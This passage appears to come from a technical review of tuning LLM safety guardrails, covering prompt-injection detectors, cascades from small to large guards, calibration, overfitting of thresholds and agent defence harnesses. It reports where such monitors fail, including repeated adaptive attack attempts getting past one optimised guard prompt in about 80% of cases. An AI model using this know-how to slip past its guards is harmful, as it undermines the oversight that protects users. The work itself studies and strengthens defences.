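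CPS, which checks safety after the search, found no acceptable prompt in 4 of 12 settings for detecting prompt injection, while CRISP, which uses safety results during the search, found one in all 12. In seven of the eight settings where both succeeded, CPS allowed at least as many harmless requests as CRISP. In one of these, it allowed 84% and CRISP 58%. Checking safety afterwards therefore worked well when the options already included a safe prompt, but using safety results during the search helped find one when they didn't.

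Limiting missed attacks made the guard block more harmless requests. In one test with GPT-5.4-mini as the guard, a prompt produced by GEPA, an ordinary optimiser, allowed 95% of harmless requests but missed 40% of attacks. CRISP's prompt, produced with a 20% limit on missed attacks, missed 14% and allowed 85% of harmless requests.

Developers can also set limits on other quantities. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes automatic prompt tuning with false alarms capped at 1%, and *READY or Not* (2026) looks for the cheapest human-review policy that meets a reliability floor. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a guard for agents with fixed rules that block an action regardless of the guard's adjustable thresholds. In its tests, changing the thresholds affected neither the share of unsafe plans caught nor the share of harmless plans blocked.

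A floor has drawbacks too. Being safer than the floor requires earns no credit, and a configuration that barely misses the floor is ruled out even if it is much cheaper. A developer could avoid the first problem by using a weighted sum to choose among the configurations that meet the floor.

### Learning when a cheap guard should pass a case on

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2026 paper, describes a cascade that passes a case to a larger guard when the smaller one is uncertain. This works only if the smaller guard's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. A well-calibrated guard that reports 90% confidence, for example, is right about 90% of the time. Across 18 guards and ten benchmarks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6% to 28%. Simple corrections to the scores brought the gap below 2.5% in most cases.

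With corrected scores, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If the small guard costs a quarter as much to run, the cascade formula implies that about 20% of cases went to the larger one. The scores are corrected after both guards are built, so a developer can get this saving with sequential design.

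Some guards rarely produce the uncertain scores this requires. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, which left almost no uncertain cases to pass on. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect reason to pass a case on, because the larger model may be wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrist scan report that a probe correctly rated as low-stakes. A router based on uncertainty sent it to a larger model, which wrongly rated it as high-stakes. The paper's router instead predicts whether the larger model would do better than the probe. With at most 35% of cases passed on, it was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the router based on uncertainty, a modest gain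 from designing the router around both models. The developer can fix either the share passed on or the accuracy, and the method then optimises the other. A developer would probably have to retrain the router when either model changed.

### Tuning to the test

The more configurations a search tries, the more likely it is that one will do well on the test by luck. Suppose a team wants 90% confidence that a filter misses no more than 1% of attacks. If it tests one filter, 230 attacks without a miss are enough. If it tests 20 filters and wants to choose freely among those that pass, a standard correction raises the number to 528. Jawad and colleagues use this correction for CPS. CRISP gets only limited information from the protected test data, so that it can't gradually fit its prompts to that data.

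Overfitting can cause a system to exceed a failure limit that it seemed to meet. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) studied routers that choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. A router tuned in the usual way exceeded its permitted failure rate on a mathematics benchmark, while one with a statistical guarantee stayed within it.

Thresholds can also work badly on new data. *UniGuard* (2026) set a guard's confidence threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On new benchmarks, a version trained to be well calibrated decided about three quarters of cases, but one without that training decided only about two fifths. The rest would have gone to a person or a larger model, at a much higher cost than planned.

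Even a statistical guarantee depends on future attacks resembling the test attacks. Real attackers adapt, and a fixed collection such as BELLS-O can't capture that. When Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per attack, at least one attempt got past GEPA's prompt in about 80% of cases. CRISP's strictest prompt let through no more than 7%, but its guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

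### Tuning again after every change

A jointly tuned configuration can stop being the best when any part changes. Mukherjee and Tanjim found their harnesses with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then used them unchanged on 12 models. The harnesses had the best combined score on eight, but other methods did better on GPT-5.4 and three reasoning models. Jawad and colleagues warn that changing the model, the users or the mix of attacks can invalidate their guarantee.

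Joint tuning can be done one part at a time. In *HARDE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's defences into parts that decide when to check an action, how to judge it and how to respond. Testing the parts separately and then changing one at a time worked better than rewriting the whole system at each step. The researchers still judged every change by whether the agent finished its task without falling for an attack. Lessons learned with one monitoring model worked less well with another.

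Closer integration can also add cost without making an agent reliably safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), restricting an agent's actions based on predicted danger raised one model's safety score by 5.8 points but lowered task completion by 4.7. Just showing the agent the predictions sometimes made it less safe.

Repeating an automatic search can be quick for a small system. Abdulkadir's search would take just over three hours at about 8 seconds a prompt. Human red-teaming is much harder to repeat. A developer with separate parts also has to retest the whole system after changing one of them, since running fewer experts, for example, reduced refusals. But the developer can often leave the other parts as they are.
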